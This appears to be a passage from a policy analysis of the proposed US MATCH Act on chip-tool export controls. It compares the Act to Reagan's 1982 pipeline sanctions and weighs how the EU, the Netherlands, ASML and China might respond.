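European leaders were furious, even Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally. In August the British government used a 1980 law to forbid four companies to obey the American order. One was John Brown Engineering, which made turbines in Scotland. The French government ordered Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver compressors it had already built. West Germany and Italy told their firms to honour their contracts. The European Community protested that the American measures broke international law, and in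 September a Dutch court refused to apply them.

Washington punished the firms that shipped by cutting them off from American goods and technology, though it soon narrowed the penalty to oil and gas equipment. Dresser-France reportedly lost access to a computer in Pittsburgh that held its technical data. But the shipments continued, and in November Reagan lifted the sanctions. He attributed this to an agreement with the allies to study their trade with the Soviet bloc together, but the French government denied having joined it. Siberian gas reached France at the start of 1984.

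The legal quarrel is nearly the same today. Washington again claims authority over European machines because of the American technology in them, and European governments again reply that they decide what leaves their territory. The charge of hypocrisy is similar too. Reagan kept selling American grain to the Soviet Union while telling Europeans to give up their contracts. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to China, which makes it awkward to tell ASML that older scanners are too dangerous to sell there. McGuire says the new defence bill would ban sales of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, which would partly answer that complaint.

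In other ways the Dutch are in a weaker position than the Europeans of 1982. The French firm Alsthom could make the pipeline's key American part, General Electric's rotors, under licence, but ASML's only source of EUV light is its subsidiary in California. The Europeans also did not share Reagan's aim, whereas the Dutch government already restricts many of the machines in question and has itself warned of the military risk.

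The biggest difference is that a president would find it harder to back down. Reagan had told the Commerce Department to impose the sanctions by changing its export regulations, and could have it reverse them when they became too damaging. The MATCH Act would be a statute, and the Secretary could delay its deadline only once, by 60 days. To back down, a president would have to persuade Congress to change the law, or have the agencies apply a lenient standard when certifying that allied rules had "the same practical effect".

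### Could Europe refuse again?

The EU has had its own blocking law since 1996. It forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. The annex covers American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The Commission could add the MATCH Act unless the member states or the European Parliament objected.

The law has a poor record. When Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU updated the list to protect companies that traded there. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project anyway, because it needed American banks and investors. A blocking law can forbid companies to obey Washington, but it can't easily make them sell to China. ASML could always find a commercial reason to send a scanner to Taiwan instead.

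The EU's anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, targets foreign governments that use or threaten trade or investment measures to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. The MATCH Act fits that description well, because countries would have to change their export rules by a set date or face restrictions. The EU could respond with tariffs, limits on American firms' access to public contracts, or curbs on their services and intellectual property. A response would need only a qualified majority of member states, so a single government friendly to Washington couldn't block it.

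Using the instrument would still be a drastic step. The procedure takes months, and the EU depends on the United States for much of its defence. In January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland, European leaders discussed the instrument but didn't use it. They seem unlikely to go further to protect scanner sales to China than to defend Danish territory, though the threat of using it could give the Dutch more leverage in negotiations.

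Toolmakers could respond by designing American content out of their machines, but this would be slow because they would have to replace every chip made with American technology as well as every controlled American part. European and Japanese firms could meanwhile start choosing non-American suppliers wherever possible, to be less exposed to the next law. American parts makers would then lose orders well before any scanner fell outside the rules.

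ASML also has some practical protection because American AI depends on its EUV scanners. TSMC needs them to make Nvidia's chips, and Intel needs them for its own, so Washington couldn't cut ASML off without severely damaging American AI. But ASML has factories, customers and executives in the United States, so smaller penalties, such as fines and prosecutions, would almost certainly be enough to make it comply, whatever the Dutch government advises.

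### What China could do

ASML could also face lawsuits or penalties in China if it stopped servicing SMIC's scanners on American orders. A 2021 Chinese law lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out foreign sanctions that discriminate against them. In April 2026, the same month members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, Beijing added rules against what it considers improper foreign jurisdiction.

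Beijing has reason to be careful with ASML, because Chinese chipmakers need its machines and whatever support it may still give. Other Dutch and Japanese industries are easier targets for retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China responded within days by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. The chips were cheap and simple, but carmakers depended on them, and Honda had to cut production in North America. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

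Rare earths give China broader leverage. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and magnets containing them, and by June some European car-parts makers had stopped production lines for lack of magnets. Toolmakers need such magnets for the motors that move wafer stages. When members of the House moved to add the MATCH Act and the two chip bills to the defence bill in July, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

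Retaliation also harms China, since each cut-off gives other countries a reason to open mines and magnet factories. But those take years to build. In the meantime, the Netherlands or Japan could suffer for a US decision, and the June text offers them no protection.

### Threats or incentives?

Milder US pressure has worked on the Dutch before. In October 2023, BIS claimed authority over some ASML scanners. Less than a year later, the Dutch government extended its own licensing to the same class of machine, which allowed ministers to present the result as a Dutch decision.

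A public deadline makes that much harder. After telling parliament that Washington wouldn't dictate Dutch policy, Sjoerdsma would find it difficult to adopt the American list by August. The threat might also damage cooperation that it can't compel. American agencies rely on Dutch officials to investigate shell companies, inspect shipments and share what ASML's engineers notice in China. A government that feels bullied can follow the letter of an agreement while offering little of this help.

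Incentives would avoid these problems, but the June text includes almost none, and agencies would only have to assess what further incentives allies might need. The sums are manageable. If ASML lost about €2 billion a year in sales at a gross margin of roughly 50%, full compensation would be about €1 billion a year. The United States could provide it through lower tariffs or subsidies for American fabs that buy ASML's machines. The Dutch and Japanese might value a promise of help against Chinese retaliation more than money.

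Supporters of the act can reply that Washington has had years to make such an offer, and that allies have had little reason to accept less than they could earn from sales. The Netherlands' decision in June to join the American-led Pax Silica pact, which Gore-Langton reported, shows that it wants to cooperate on chips, but it may still need pressure to give up selling the NXT:1980i to China.

The June text would let the United States and an ally make a deal without announcing it. The agencies may submit their certification to Congress confidentially, and an ally's rules need only have the same practical effect as America's. The Dutch could keep a law that names no country, refuse the licences that most worry American officials, and get compensation in return. But they would have to refuse nearly every application for a listed tool, because the act requires the agencies to reimpose American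 controls if an ally's licensing becomes materially more lenient.
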